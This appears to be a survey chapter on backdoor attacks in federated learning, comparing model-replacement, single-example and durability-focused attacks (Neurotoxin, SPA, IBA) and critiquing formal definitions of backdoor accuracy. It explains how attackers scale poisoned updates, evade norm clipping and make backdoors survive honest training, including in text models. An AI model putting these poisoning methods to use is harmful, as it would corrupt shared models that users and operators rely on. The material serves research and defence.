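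### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and Reddit

Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2020) tested the attack with plain averaging on two tasks. They mainly used semantic backdoors, which respond to features of unmodified inputs.

The image-classification experiment divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, and the server selected ten per round. The model was a light, 2.7-million-parameter version of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. The attacker wanted the model to classify one of three kinds of car picture as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes (21 pictures in the dataset) or cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12 pictures). A malicious client trained on 640 ordinary pictures and all but three of the backdoor pictures. It put 20 backdoor pictures in each batch of 64 and made six passes through the data, while honest clients made two.

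For word prediction, the Reddit users had an average of 247 posts each, and the server selected 100 users per round. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that processes text word by word, with 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The attacker wanted the model to suggest the last word of a chosen sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious", after the words before it. A malicious client replaced the endings of 1,000 sequences of ordinary text with this sentence and trained on them, counting only errors on the last word.

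The global learning rate $\eta$ was 1 for CIFAR-10 and 800 for Reddit, and the attacker used $\gamma = 100$ for both. In the single-round attack, the server selected one malicious client once, after five ordinary rounds. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% on both datasets, while data poisoning failed. The backdoor then faded gradually, and main-task accuracy did not suffer. On CIFAR-10, setting $\eta = 1$ put data poisoning at a disadvantage, because its update would have counted ten times as much if the server had fully averaged the ten selected clients' updates.

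The repeated attack avoids some of that unfairness. The attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients, the server selected clients at random, and the researchers averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with one malicious client (1% of the total) did as well as data poisoning with 20 (20%).

The Reddit comparison of eight malicious clients with 400 data poisoners comes from the paper's introduction, but the results section gives the data poisoner 2.5% of the clients, which would be about 2,000. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients than data poisoning. The backdoor accuracy of 50% was high for this task, since next-word predictors guess at most about 20% of ordinary words correctly.

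Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy for CIFAR-10 on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out pictures. High accuracy on these versions means the model had not just memorised the training pictures. But three pictures are weak evidence that it would mislabel green cars in general.

In further tests on the Reddit model, $\gamma = 100$ gave the next global model a backdoor accuracy of 100%, as the formula predicts. Smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, so the global model did not have to reach $X$. Larger factors did not ruin main-task accuracy, which leaves room for error if the attacker does not know $n$ or $\eta$. One malicious update could also implant ten sentences at once, with at least 90% backdoor accuracy on each and a drop of less than 1% in main-task accuracy.

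The length of the malicious update depended on the backdoor. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the update had a length of 53.3. Changing the last word to the rarer "palatable" raised the length to 89.5, and changing it to the common "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. Replacing "is" in the original sentence with the much rarer "tastes" halved the length to 26.7. A model needs less change to learn a common answer to an unusual phrase, so a limit on update length restricts some backdoors much more than others.

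Model replacement also worked when the trigger was a pattern of pixels stamped onto the picture, while data poisoning left backdoor accuracy at 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. For this trigger, the attacker needed about 20,000 ordinary pictures instead of 640, because with fewer, the model classified most pictures as birds, whether or not they were stamped.

### One wrong answer at a time

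Bhagoji and colleagues studied a narrower attack in the same year. A single malicious client usually tried to make the model misclassify one chosen input, so $D_{adv}$ contained one example. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing and footwear, the attacker wanted the model to label a sandal as a sneaker. On a second dataset, drawn from the US census, the attacker wanted the model to predict the wrong income bracket for one person. The experiments used either ten clients, which all trained in every round, or 100 clients, from which the server selected ten at random. All clients had similar data.

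In the basic attack with ten clients, the malicious client trained only on the sandal labelled "sneaker" and multiplied its update by 10. The global model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker rose from 0.63 in round 2 to 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4. The model still became accurate on the other pictures.

Unlike model replacement, this does not require the malicious client's own model to perform well on the main task. That model was far less accurate on ordinary pictures than the global model, which learned the main task from the honest clients. The malicious update also changed fewer parameters than an honest one, and by smaller amounts, which probably limited how much it interfered with the honest clients' training.

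Data poisoning failed in this set-up, even when the malicious client added 1,000 copies of the sandal image, labelled "sneaker", to its ordinary data. When Bhagoji and colleagues then scaled up the update trained on this mixed data, the global model performed worse, because scaling amplified the ordinary learning as well as the malicious part.

That seems to contradict the success of model replacement, which also multiplies an update from mixed data. The stage of training probably explains the difference. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked from the first rounds, when the honest updates do not cancel out, and they say that model replacement is ineffective before convergence. In the formula for the error, $X$ already includes an ordinary training step, and the honest clients' step $\frac{\eta}{n} H$ is added to it. Early in training the model therefore overshoots, as the parameter did when it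 landed at 1.45.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue in turn that the single-example attack boosts learning on the malicious examples in a way that makes the model forget them quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They add that the attack changes the answer for one arbitrary picture, not for every picture with some feature, and that it does not converge on large networks. Model replacement needs one well-timed round and a competent $X$, whereas the single-example attack can begin early but depends on frequent participation.

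Bhagoji and colleagues also tried to estimate the unknown sum $H$ by assuming that honest clients would send the same updates as in the round before. Subtracting this estimate from the finished update, as the exact formula suggests, made the attack less successful and disturbed the global model's training. The attack worked better when they trained the malicious update from the point they expected the honest updates to reach, which raised confidence in round 2 from 0.63 to 0.82.

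The scaling factor compensates for averaging, so an attacker needs less scaling, or none, when the server combines updates differently. Bhagoji and colleagues tested a server that takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. Although the attacker did not scale its update, the global model's confidence in the wrong answer was close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. An attacker can also train its update to resemble honest ones, and both groups tested versions of their attacks that did this.

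### Attack strength under common conditions

In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues re-ran model replacement and several later attacks under the same conditions to compare them fairly. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and, as in most earlier work, began only after the model had converged. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten selected per round, the attack began after 2,000 rounds of clean training, when main-task accuracy was 74%. The second image task used FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, with 30 selected per round.

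In the repeated attacks, the server selected clients at random for 300 rounds, and malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples without scaling their updates. The fixed-pattern trigger was a small, unchanging patch, and the distributed-pattern trigger was a patch divided among the malicious clients. Edge-case attacks used rare natural inputs. IBA, like A3FL, optimised its trigger against the current global model. In the single-round attack, malicious clients used the fixed pattern and model replacement. The table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent, averaged over 30 rounds.

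| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, norm clipping | Handwriting, plain averaging | Handwriting, norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, fixed pattern, scaled | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed pattern | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Repeated, distributed pattern | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Repeated, edge-case | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Repeated, A3FL | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
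| Repeated, IBA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

Against plain averaging, model replacement was as strong as the original paper had found. One round of scaled updates was more effective than 300 rounds of unscaled updates with the same kind of trigger. With norm clipping, the unscaled attack was more effective. Clipping stopped the scaled attack almost completely but barely affected the unscaled attack, whose updates were small enough to pass. Similarly, the cap in the one-parameter example cuts an update of 100 to 2 but leaves an update of 1 unchanged.

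Mislabelled data had done poorly in the early experiments, but the unscaled attacks succeeded here because the attacker had many more chances to submit poisoned updates. It controlled 10% of the clients, so on average it had one client in each round on CIFAR-10 and three on the handwriting task. A higher server learning rate also helped the unscaled fixed-pattern attack while the attack was under way, because each poisoned update moved the global model further.

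The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as scaling. IBA reached 100% on CIFAR-10 without enlarging any update. However, Dao and colleagues found that IBA's trigger produced the target label for up to 60% of test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. Much of the attack's measured strength therefore came from adversarial examples rather than from a change to the global model.

Some published results also depended on programming errors. The original code for A3FL allowed poisoned images to have pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this. In a later version of their study, they report that such errors had inflated the results of several attacks, and that several popular methods had only limited performance under standard settings.

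Model replacement was also effective on text. Dao and colleagues tested it for 200 rounds on the Reddit task and on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets that the model had to classify as positive or negative. Backdoor accuracy stayed above 95% on both. Main-task accuracy suffered little, apart from an initial drop of more than 3% on the tweets, from which the model recovered. But an attacker with 10% of the clients would control over 8,000 Reddit users, about a thousand times as many as the eight in the original repeated attack. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether eight clients are enough.

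Researchers still use model replacement as a standard test. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based defence, uses the same server formula and scaling factor, and *CARVY-FL* takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its primary threat. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the method highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. The clipping results support that judgement for servers that can limit the length of each update, but a single scaled update can still be enough to implant a backdoor if the server averages whatever it receives.

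## Whether the backdoor lasts

After an attacker stops, the server keeps averaging honest updates, which usually lowers backdoor accuracy. Möllering therefore argues that the effectiveness of an attack on federated learning should be measured by durability as well as backdoor accuracy. A backdoor that works on every green car today may be gone in ten rounds, well before the server releases the model to users.

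### Why honest training erodes a backdoor

A backdoor fades faster if honest clients have correctly labelled pictures of green cars, because training on them counteracts the backdoor. But it can also fade when no honest client has such pictures, because the main task uses many of the same parameters. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with a backdoor that depends on a single parameter. Suppose the backdoor needs the parameter to be 1, and each round of honest training moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0. The parameter falls to 0.9 after one round and to 0.48 after seven. If honest clients never change the parameter, it stays at 1 and the backdoor survives.

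The same effect occurs in language models. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier attacks could not use a single word as a trigger because updates from honest clients almost always overwrote the parameters that represent that word.

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that stops seeing examples of one task gradually loses the ability to do it while learning another. According to *Chameleon* (2023), honest examples that carry the target label, such as ordinary pictures of birds, can slow the forgetting. If the model represents green cars and birds similarly, training on real birds helps preserve the backdoor. The Chameleon attack therefore trains the model to make the two representations more similar.

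### Möllering's single and repeated attacks

Möllering tested durability on CIFAR-10 with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' three car backdoors (green paint, racing stripes and a striped wall). Each round again used ten of 100 clients, and the network had about 800,000 parameters. The malicious client mixed roughly 31% backdoor pictures with ordinary ones, trained for twice as long as usual at half the learning rate, and scaled up its update.

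A single malicious update did not create a lasting backdoor. For the green-car backdoor, a scaling factor of 20 raised backdoor accuracy strongly but lowered main-task accuracy by about 30%, which any accuracy check would detect. A factor of 10 barely affected the main task but produced a weaker backdoor, and both backdoors vanished quickly. For the racing-stripe backdoor, a factor of 10 made backdoor accuracy much higher for only one round, and it was back at its usual level after five rounds.

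In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, the main task did not suffer and the backdoor faded gradually. Their server applied only a tenth of the average update, which may explain part of the difference from Möllering's results. If Möllering's server applied the whole average, as in ordinary federated averaging, each round of honest training would have moved the model ten times as far and erased the backdoor sooner. A factor of 20 would also have pushed the model well past the attacker's target.

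The "usual level" was above zero for the green and striped cars, because the model classified some of those test images as birds by chance throughout training. It did not do this with the cars in front of the wall. Möllering attributes the errors to green cars being fairly common and the model being only about 80% accurate. Each backdoor's test set was 1,000 noisy copies of three pictures, so one picture that the clean model misclassified could have put the starting level near 33%. A backdoor has disappeared when its accuracy returns to its usual level, even if that is well above zero.

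Möllering then had a malicious client take part in every tenth round, which is how often, on average, the server would select any particular client out of 100. This attack was less conspicuous, and it worked better when the clients' data were unbalanced, with backdoor accuracy staying high for relatively long. Möllering's explanation is that unbalanced data make main-task accuracy fluctuate anyway, so the attacker can steer the model without standing out.

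In this repeated attack, however, at most nine honest rounds separated one malicious update from the next. High backdoor accuracy under that schedule means that the backdoor survived short gaps, but it is not evidence that the backdoor would last after the attacker left.

### Persistence after the last malicious update

Lian and colleagues turned this distinction into a definition in November 2026. Let $G^T$ be the global model just after the last malicious update, and suppose that all later updates are honest. Post-stop persistence after $t$ rounds is then

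$$B(G^{T+t}), \quad \text{reported together with } A(G^{T+t}),$$

where $B$ is backdoor accuracy on inputs with the complete trigger and $A$ is main-task accuracy. Both have to come from the same round, because a broken model that labels every picture "bird" would have a backdoor accuracy of 100%.

Lian and colleagues call success measured while poisoning continues "exposure" rather than persistence. By that definition, Möllering's experiment with a repeated attack measured exposure, as did many later experiments. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several cooperating clients, and 12 of those studies reported no period in which only honest clients participated.

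Their experiments show that exposure can be misleading. Four malicious clients used the same pixel trigger on two schedules. On the spread-out schedule, the server selected clients at random for 200 rounds. On the concentrated schedule, all four took part in each of 20 consecutive rounds. Both schedules had the same expected number of malicious updates and were followed by 100 honest rounds. The table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs without a defence. Fashion-MNIST is the set of clothing pictures, and the networks range from a simple fully connected network to the deep image-recognition networks ResNet-18 and VGG-11.

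| Data and network | Spread out, at the stop | Spread out, 100 rounds later | Concentrated, at the stop | Concentrated, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 92.0 | 67.3 | 95.8 | 30.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 94.4 | 79.3 | 98.5 | 43.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 97.8 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 53.2 | 92.0 | 32.0 |
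| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 35.1 |

In every row, the concentrated attack was ahead of the spread-out one when it stopped but behind it 100 rounds later. Measuring only at the stop would therefore wrongly suggest that the concentrated attack is more dangerous. The spread-out attack probably lasts longer because honest clients train between its malicious updates, so the changes that accumulate are the ones that survive honest training. The backdoor also faded far less in the fully connected network than in the others.

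Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, also conclude that peak backdoor accuracy predicts persistence poorly, but their evidence is weaker. They trained a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video with four clients, one of which taught the model to label such events as normal if the scene was dark. Under federated averaging, continuous attacks, which poisoned every round of the attack phase, reached a mean peak backdoor accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for intermittent attacks, which poisoned only some rounds. But in one setting, the intermittent attack took 250 rounds to settle below 25%, compared with 53 for the continuous attack.

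Averaged over all five settings, the gap shrinks to 120 rounds for the occasional attack and 82 for the continuous one. The order reverses under FedProx, a variant that discourages local models from moving far from the global one, with 119 rounds for the occasional attack and 136 for the continuous one. Backdoor accuracy also rebounded after it had supposedly settled. Under federated averaging, the occasional attack kept backdoor accuracy above 25% for an average of 336 rounds, which would be impossible if accuracy had stayed below that level from round 120 onwards.

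Darkness is a natural trigger, so the baseline problem with Möllering's green cars applies here too. A detector misses some events in dark scenes even without an attack, and Kaur and colleagues do not state what share theirs missed before the attack. If that share was close to 25%, part of the long tail they measured is ordinary error.

### Measures of durability since 2022

*Neurotoxin* made durability the main object of an attack. The attacker changes only parameters that honest clients change little, using the previous round's global update as a guide. To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues defined a backdoor's lifespan as

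$$l = \max\{\,t : B(G^{T+t}) > \kappa\,\},$$

with the threshold $\kappa$ set to 50%. In words, they describe the lifespan as the first round in which backdoor accuracy drops below the threshold, but the formula picks out the last round in which it is above. The two differ when accuracy fluctuates. If it is 80%, 45%, 60% and 40% in four successive rounds and stays low afterwards, the first drop comes in round 2, while the formula gives 3.

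Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin mainly on next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with ten clients per round and a server that clipped updates. With an ordinary attack, backdoor accuracy fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Across all ten of their tasks, which also include sentiment analysis and image recognition, they report that Neurotoxin doubled the backdoor's durability.

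Lian and colleagues did not find this advantage in their image experiments, where a single malicious client used an adapted version of Neurotoxin. 100 rounds after the attack, the client's mean backdoor accuracy was 0.1 to 4.8 percentage points lower than an ordinary attacker's, depending on the dataset and network. They caution that their adaptation may be weaker than the tuned original.

Later researchers often report backdoor accuracy after a fixed number of honest rounds rather than the backdoor's lifespan. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many malicious clients on different combinations of trigger pieces and measured what they call attack persistence. After 120 honest rounds, backdoor accuracy was 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on a traffic-sign dataset. A persistence figure is therefore hard to interpret without the dataset and the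 number of rounds.

Two attacks from 2025 went much further by trying to keep honest training from interfering with the backdoor at all. *SPA* ties the trigger to the features the model already uses to recognise the target class. In the experiment, three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and backdoor accuracy stayed above 90% for the roughly 900 rounds left in training. This result therefore gives only a minimum for how long the backdoor lasts.

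Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, attribute fading to the overlap between the backdoor and the main task. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the trigger to maximise the difference between the model's outputs for the same picture with and without it. They tested durability on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data and FLAME, a defence that filters and clips updates and adds noise. After the malicious clients left at round 400, backdoor accuracy remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while it gradually declined for Neurotoxin and for a plain pixel patch. Adding the adjusted trigger to Neurotoxin also made it last longer.

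These results are strong, but they do not establish that honest training left an implanted backdoor intact. Dao and colleagues found with IBA that an optimised trigger can fool a model that nobody has poisoned, in which case honest training has no implanted behaviour to erase. Wang and colleagues argue that their trigger does more than push pictures across a class boundary, but their durability test compares the attack with other attacks, not with the same trigger on a clean model. Some of the apparent durability could therefore come from the trigger rather than from any change in the parameters.

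### Absorption as a defence

If honest training removes backdoors, a model's owner might rely on it for protection. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) worked out when honest training is enough. In their setting, the owner assigns each training step to one outside trainer, whose result becomes the next model without any averaging.

They define the absorption lifespan $\pi$ as the number of consecutive honest steps for which backdoor accuracy stays at or above a threshold, 50% in their experiments. One more honest step takes it below. Their model assumes that a single malicious step in between restores the backdoor completely, so the owner needs $\pi + 1$ honest steps in a row. If each step goes to an honest trainer with probability $q$, the expected wait is

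$$\mu = \frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{(1-q)\,q^{\pi+1}}.$$

The table shows what this means for two backdoors, one with a lifespan of 5 steps and one with a lifespan of 10.

| Absorption lifespan $\pi$ | Steps needed if the attacker has left | Expected steps with 10% malicious trainers | Expected steps with 50% malicious trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 8.8 | 126 |
| 10 | 11 | 21.9 | 4,094 |

A backdoor that would fade within a few steps after the attacker leaves can thus survive for thousands of steps while the attacker stays. Doubling its lifespan also matters much more when malicious trainers are common.

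Seddik and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 trainers, half of them malicious. Honest training occasionally suppressed the backdoor, but it kept returning, and final backdoor accuracy was 99.52%. The owner then checked a random 10% of the steps and made trainers caught cheating less likely to be selected again. Backdoor accuracy fell to 7.20%, with no loss on the main task and less than 3% extra computing time.

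The step counts do not transfer to federated averaging, where honest updates dilute every malicious one in the same round. The checks are also hard to transfer, because the server in federated learning cannot see the clients' data. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not know when training will end. An attacker who knew this could poison the last few steps before release, and the backdoor would not have to survive any honest training.

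## Measuring a backdoor: the general definition and label flipping

Any measure of a backdoor's strength or durability depends on which inputs the researchers count and what they compare the result with. Möllering's thesis formally defines both. Möllering wrote it between March and August 2019 at NEC Laboratories Europe in Heidelberg, for the French engineering school EURECOM and the University of Twente. The thesis proposes defences against semantic backdoors only, so Möllering needed a way to distinguish them from other types and a test of whether an attack had succeeded.

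Möllering defines a backdoored classifier by its behaviour, regardless of how it was trained or what the attacker did. The same definition can therefore cover both centrally trained and federated models, whether the attacker poisoned the data or the updates. The drawback is that a model nobody attacked may also satisfy the definitions, because they don't mention an attacker.

### Earlier formal definitions

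At least three papers had formally defined backdoors before the thesis claimed to be first, although none of them used the same types.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outside company to train a network. The user accepts the network only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a chosen level, $a^*$. The function $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equals 1 if the input $x$ contains the backdoor trigger and 0 otherwise. A malicious company wants a network that reaches $a^*$ but gives a different answer from an honestly trained network whenever $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$.

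*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the attacker by a target label, a secret key $k$ and a function $\Sigma$ that turns the key into a set of backdoor inputs. In a face-recognition system, the key could be a particular pair of reading glasses, and $\Sigma(k)$ would contain pictures of people wearing them. The attacker wants the system to give these inputs the target label with high probability, for example above 90%, and still perform well on normal inputs. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of key, a single input and a pattern that many inputs can share.

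Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used backdoors as watermarks. A network's owner trains it to give wrong answers on a secret set of inputs, and can later prove ownership by showing knowledge of those answers. The backdoor consists of a trigger set $T$ and a function $T_L$ that assigns a wrong label to every input in it. If $\bar{D}$ is the set of all inputs that have a correct label, a network $f^*$ is backdoored when

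$$\Pr_{x \in \bar{D} \setminus T}[f^*(x) \ne f(x)] \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \in T}[f^*(x) \ne T_L(x)] \le \epsilon.$$

In words, the network gives the correct label outside the trigger set and the owner's wrong label inside it, with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ in both cases.

Möllering's claim is therefore too broad if it means that nobody had formally defined a backdoor before. The thesis added separate definitions for label flipping, semantic backdoors and trojan backdoors (in which the attacker adds a trigger to the input).

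### Definition 1: backdoor accuracy

Let $X$ be a set of inputs and $X_y$ the inputs in $X$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker chooses a set $X^*$ from $X_y$ and a target label $y_t$. The backdoor accuracy of a model $f^*$ is then

$$B_{X^*,y_t}(f^*) = \frac{1}{|X^*|} \sum_{x \in X^*} \mathbf{1}[f^*(x) = y_t].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the chosen inputs that the model labels $y_t$. The formula then divides by $|X^*|$, the number of chosen inputs. In the green-car attack, $y$ is "car", $X^*$ contains the green cars and $y_t$ is "bird".

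All inputs in $X^*$ must belong to one class. In a footnote, Möllering accepts that a definition for several classes would also make sense, but says that the one-class version covers every attack in the thesis and keeps the notation simple. An attack on several classes therefore requires a separate measurement for each class. For example, the thesis describes a *BadNets* experiment in which a trigger made the model label every class $i$ as class $i+1$. Under Definition 1, this is a collection of backdoors, each with its own source class and target label.

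Measuring backdoor accuracy separately for each class can be more informative than a single combined measurement. Suppose a pixel pattern produces the target label for every input from eight classes but for only 10% of inputs from a ninth. If the classes are equally large, the combined backdoor accuracy is 90%, which hides the near-failure on the ninth class.

Definition 1 does not require $y$ and $y_t$ to differ. If both are "bird", a clean model that recognises 92% of birds has a backdoor accuracy of 92%. The smallest fix is to require $y \ne y_t$, as Möllering does in the later definitions of semantic and trojan backdoors.

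The same problem arises when researchers stamp a trigger on a test set that contains every class. With ten equal classes, a tenth of the inputs already have the target label, so a clean model with 92% accuracy has an attack success rate of 9.2% even if it never mislabels another class as the target. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a federated defence, avoids this by counting only test inputs whose true label is not the target.

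### Definition 2: targeted misclassification

Definition 2 combines backdoor accuracy with accuracy on the main task. A classifier $f^*$ has what Möllering calls a targeted misclassification functionality, compared with the clean model $f_\theta$, if

$$\mathrm{acc}_{D_{test}}(f^*) \approx \mathrm{acc}_{D_{test}}(f_\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad B_{D_{adv},y_t}(f^*) \approx 1.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_{D_{test}}$ is main-task accuracy on the test set $D_{test}$. The attacker's set $D_{adv}$ corresponds to $X^*$, but it also includes the true labels. The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as the clean model on ordinary test data and give the target label to nearly all the attacker's inputs.

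The definition's text refers to "the test data set $D_{train}$", but its formula uses $D_{test}$. The $D_{train}$ is almost certainly a slip. Elsewhere, the thesis reserves $D_{test}$ for judging a finished model, because a model can do well on its training data but not on new data.

Möllering points out that an attacker can keep accuracy the same by correcting as many errors as the attack adds, which is easier if the model still has many errors to correct. The thesis's clean model reached 82% accuracy, so it mislabelled about 1,800 of the 10,000 test pictures. An attacked model that mislabelled 50 more cars but corrected 50 of those errors would have the same accuracy.

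The comparison also requires a clean model. Researchers can run the training twice, with and without the attack, but a server under attack has only one run. Gu and colleagues avoid needing a second model by using a fixed level $a^*$. Kaur and colleagues use the five rounds before the attack as their baseline, which is possible only if those rounds were clean.

### Definition 3: label flipping

Label flipping makes a model mislabel a whole class, for example all cars as birds. If $C$ is the attacked class, $f^{-1}(\{C\})$ is the set of all inputs whose correct label is $C$. A model has a label-flipping functionality if

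$$\mathrm{acc}_{D_{test} \setminus f^{-1}(\{C\})}(f^*) \approx \mathrm{acc}_{D_{test} \setminus f^{-1}(\{C\})}(f_\theta)$$

and

$$f^*(x) = y_t \ne f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in f^{-1}(\{C\}).$$

The backslash removes the attacked class from the test set, so the accuracy condition applies only to the other classes. The thesis confusingly calls $C$ the "target class", a term Definition 1 uses for the class the attacker wants the model to predict. If the attack makes the model label cars as birds, $C$ is "car" and $y_t$ is "bird".

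Removing $C$ from the accuracy condition can change whether an attack satisfies it. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and the clean model classifies 92% of each correctly. If label flipping reduces accuracy on cars to zero and doesn't affect the other classes, overall accuracy falls to $0.9 \times 92\% = 82.8\%$. Accuracy on the other nine classes is still 92%, so the accuracy condition in Definition 3 holds. Definition 2 compares 82.8% with 92%, so its accuracy condition fails on any ordinary reading of "close to".

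More generally, if a backdoor affects a share $p$ of the test inputs and the clean model classifies a share $a$ of those correctly, accuracy falls by $p \times a$, provided the other predictions stay the same. The table uses $a = 92\%$.

| Inputs that the model mislabels | Share of the test set | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Five green cars among 10,000 pictures | 0.05% | 0.05 |
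| One of 100 equal classes | 1% | 0.92 |
| One of 20 equal classes | 5% | 4.6 |
| One of ten equal classes | 10% | 9.2 |

Whether a flipped class satisfies Definition 2 therefore depends on how common the class is. On a task with 100 classes, an attacker could flip one of them and lose less than a percentage point of accuracy.

Möllering considers label flipping easy to detect because it noticeably lowers main-task accuracy. Gu and colleagues had made the same objection to an earlier attack on collaborative training that poisoned 10% of the data and made the model misclassify one class with 99% success. They expected a validation set to expose the attack. The table supports this objection for tasks with few classes, like those in the thesis, but not for tasks with many.

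The definition that Adi and colleagues use would count a flipped class as a backdoor however large the class is, because the accuracy condition excludes the whole trigger set. The model would meet that condition even though it no longer recognises any cars.

Definition 3 is also stricter than Definition 2 because it requires the wrong label for every possible input in the class. An attack that succeeds on 99% of cars would not qualify, and nobody could check the condition on all possible pictures of cars. The smallest fix is to measure backdoor accuracy on the test pictures of class $C$ and require it to be close to 1, as in Definition 2.

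### How close is close?

Definition 2 uses "close to" twice without a threshold, and researchers set very different standards. Chen and colleagues give 90% as an example of a high success rate. Nguyen and colleagues require a "significant" rate without giving a number. Dao and colleagues count a backdoor as alive as long as its accuracy stays above 50%. Their repeated fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 averaged 58.2%, which is above their threshold but not "close to 1".

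The smallest repair is to state two tolerances. With $A$ for main-task accuracy and $B$ for backdoor accuracy, Definition 2 becomes

$$A(f_\theta) - A(f^*) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad B(f^*) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The two error rates need separate tolerances. Adi and colleagues use the same $\epsilon$ for both, which loosens the backdoor requirement when the model is mediocre. A network with 82% accuracy qualifies only if $\epsilon$ is at least 18%, and then a backdoor accuracy of 82% is also enough.

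The value of $\epsilon$ should be larger than the normal variation between rounds, or it may look like damage from an attack. Kaur and colleagues set a limit of 5% because accuracy in their system fluctuated by 2–3% without an attack. But a high limit lets the attacker affect many more inputs. A limit of five percentage points would allow an attacker to flip one of 20 equal classes, as the table shows.

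The right $\delta$ depends on how the attacker will use the backdoor. An attacker who wants a car to misread a particular sign may have only one chance and so need a high backdoor accuracy, but someone who can submit many pictures to a face-recognition system can succeed with a much lower one. At a backdoor accuracy of 20%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 89%. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) studies attacks that deliberately keep the success rate low. These attacks do not meet Definition 2 unless $\delta$ is large, even though they may work well for the attacker.

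Small test sets also limit which thresholds make sense. CIFAR-10 has only 12 pictures of cars in front of a striped wall. If researchers tested all 12, one failure would reduce backdoor accuracy to 91.7%, so any higher threshold would require a perfect result.

### Errors that the clean model already makes

Definition 2 compares main-task accuracy with that of the clean model but does not do the same for backdoor accuracy. Errors that the model would have made anyway therefore count towards the attacker's success. This affected the thesis's own experiments, in which the model labelled some green cars as birds before any attack.

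Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much ordinary error can contribute to backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack they studied, on a centrally trained network, changes only the training labels and adds a pattern to the images at test time. For comparison, they trained a clean network of the same kind on correct labels and tested it on the same patterned images. It labelled 0.1% of trucks as deer but 6.1% of dogs as cats. A backdoor accuracy of 7% would therefore be mostly ordinary error if the attack targeted dogs to be labelled as cats, but almost entirely due to the attack if it targeted trucks to be labelled as deer.

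The smallest repair is to measure the clean model on the same inputs and require a minimum gain, $\gamma$:

$$B(f^*) - B(f_\theta) \ge \gamma.$$

In *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* (2023), the attacker wanted to control the ratings that a federated recommender system predicted for one user. The researchers also measured the success score without an attack, to exclude successes that came from the data.

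*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a different correction, counting only inputs that the backdoored model labels correctly without the trigger. This removes ordinary errors, but not errors that the trigger would also cause in a clean model. IBA's trigger, for example, produced the target label for up to 60% of test images on an unpoisoned model. Many of those images would pass the filter because the backdoored model labels them correctly without the trigger. If the final backdoor accuracy is 100%, the gain over the clean model could be as little as 40 percentage points. The filter also can't be applied to green cars, because there is no version of the picture without the green.

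### Sets without a common feature

Möllering informally describes a backdoor as a response to specific characteristics of the data. Definition 2 has no such requirement, so $X^*$ can be any collection of inputs from one class, including one that somebody picks after looking at the model's mistakes. Suppose a clean model labels five test images of cars as birds. If $X^*$ consists of those five images, the model has 100% backdoor accuracy and the same main-task accuracy as a clean model, so it has a backdoor by Definition 2.

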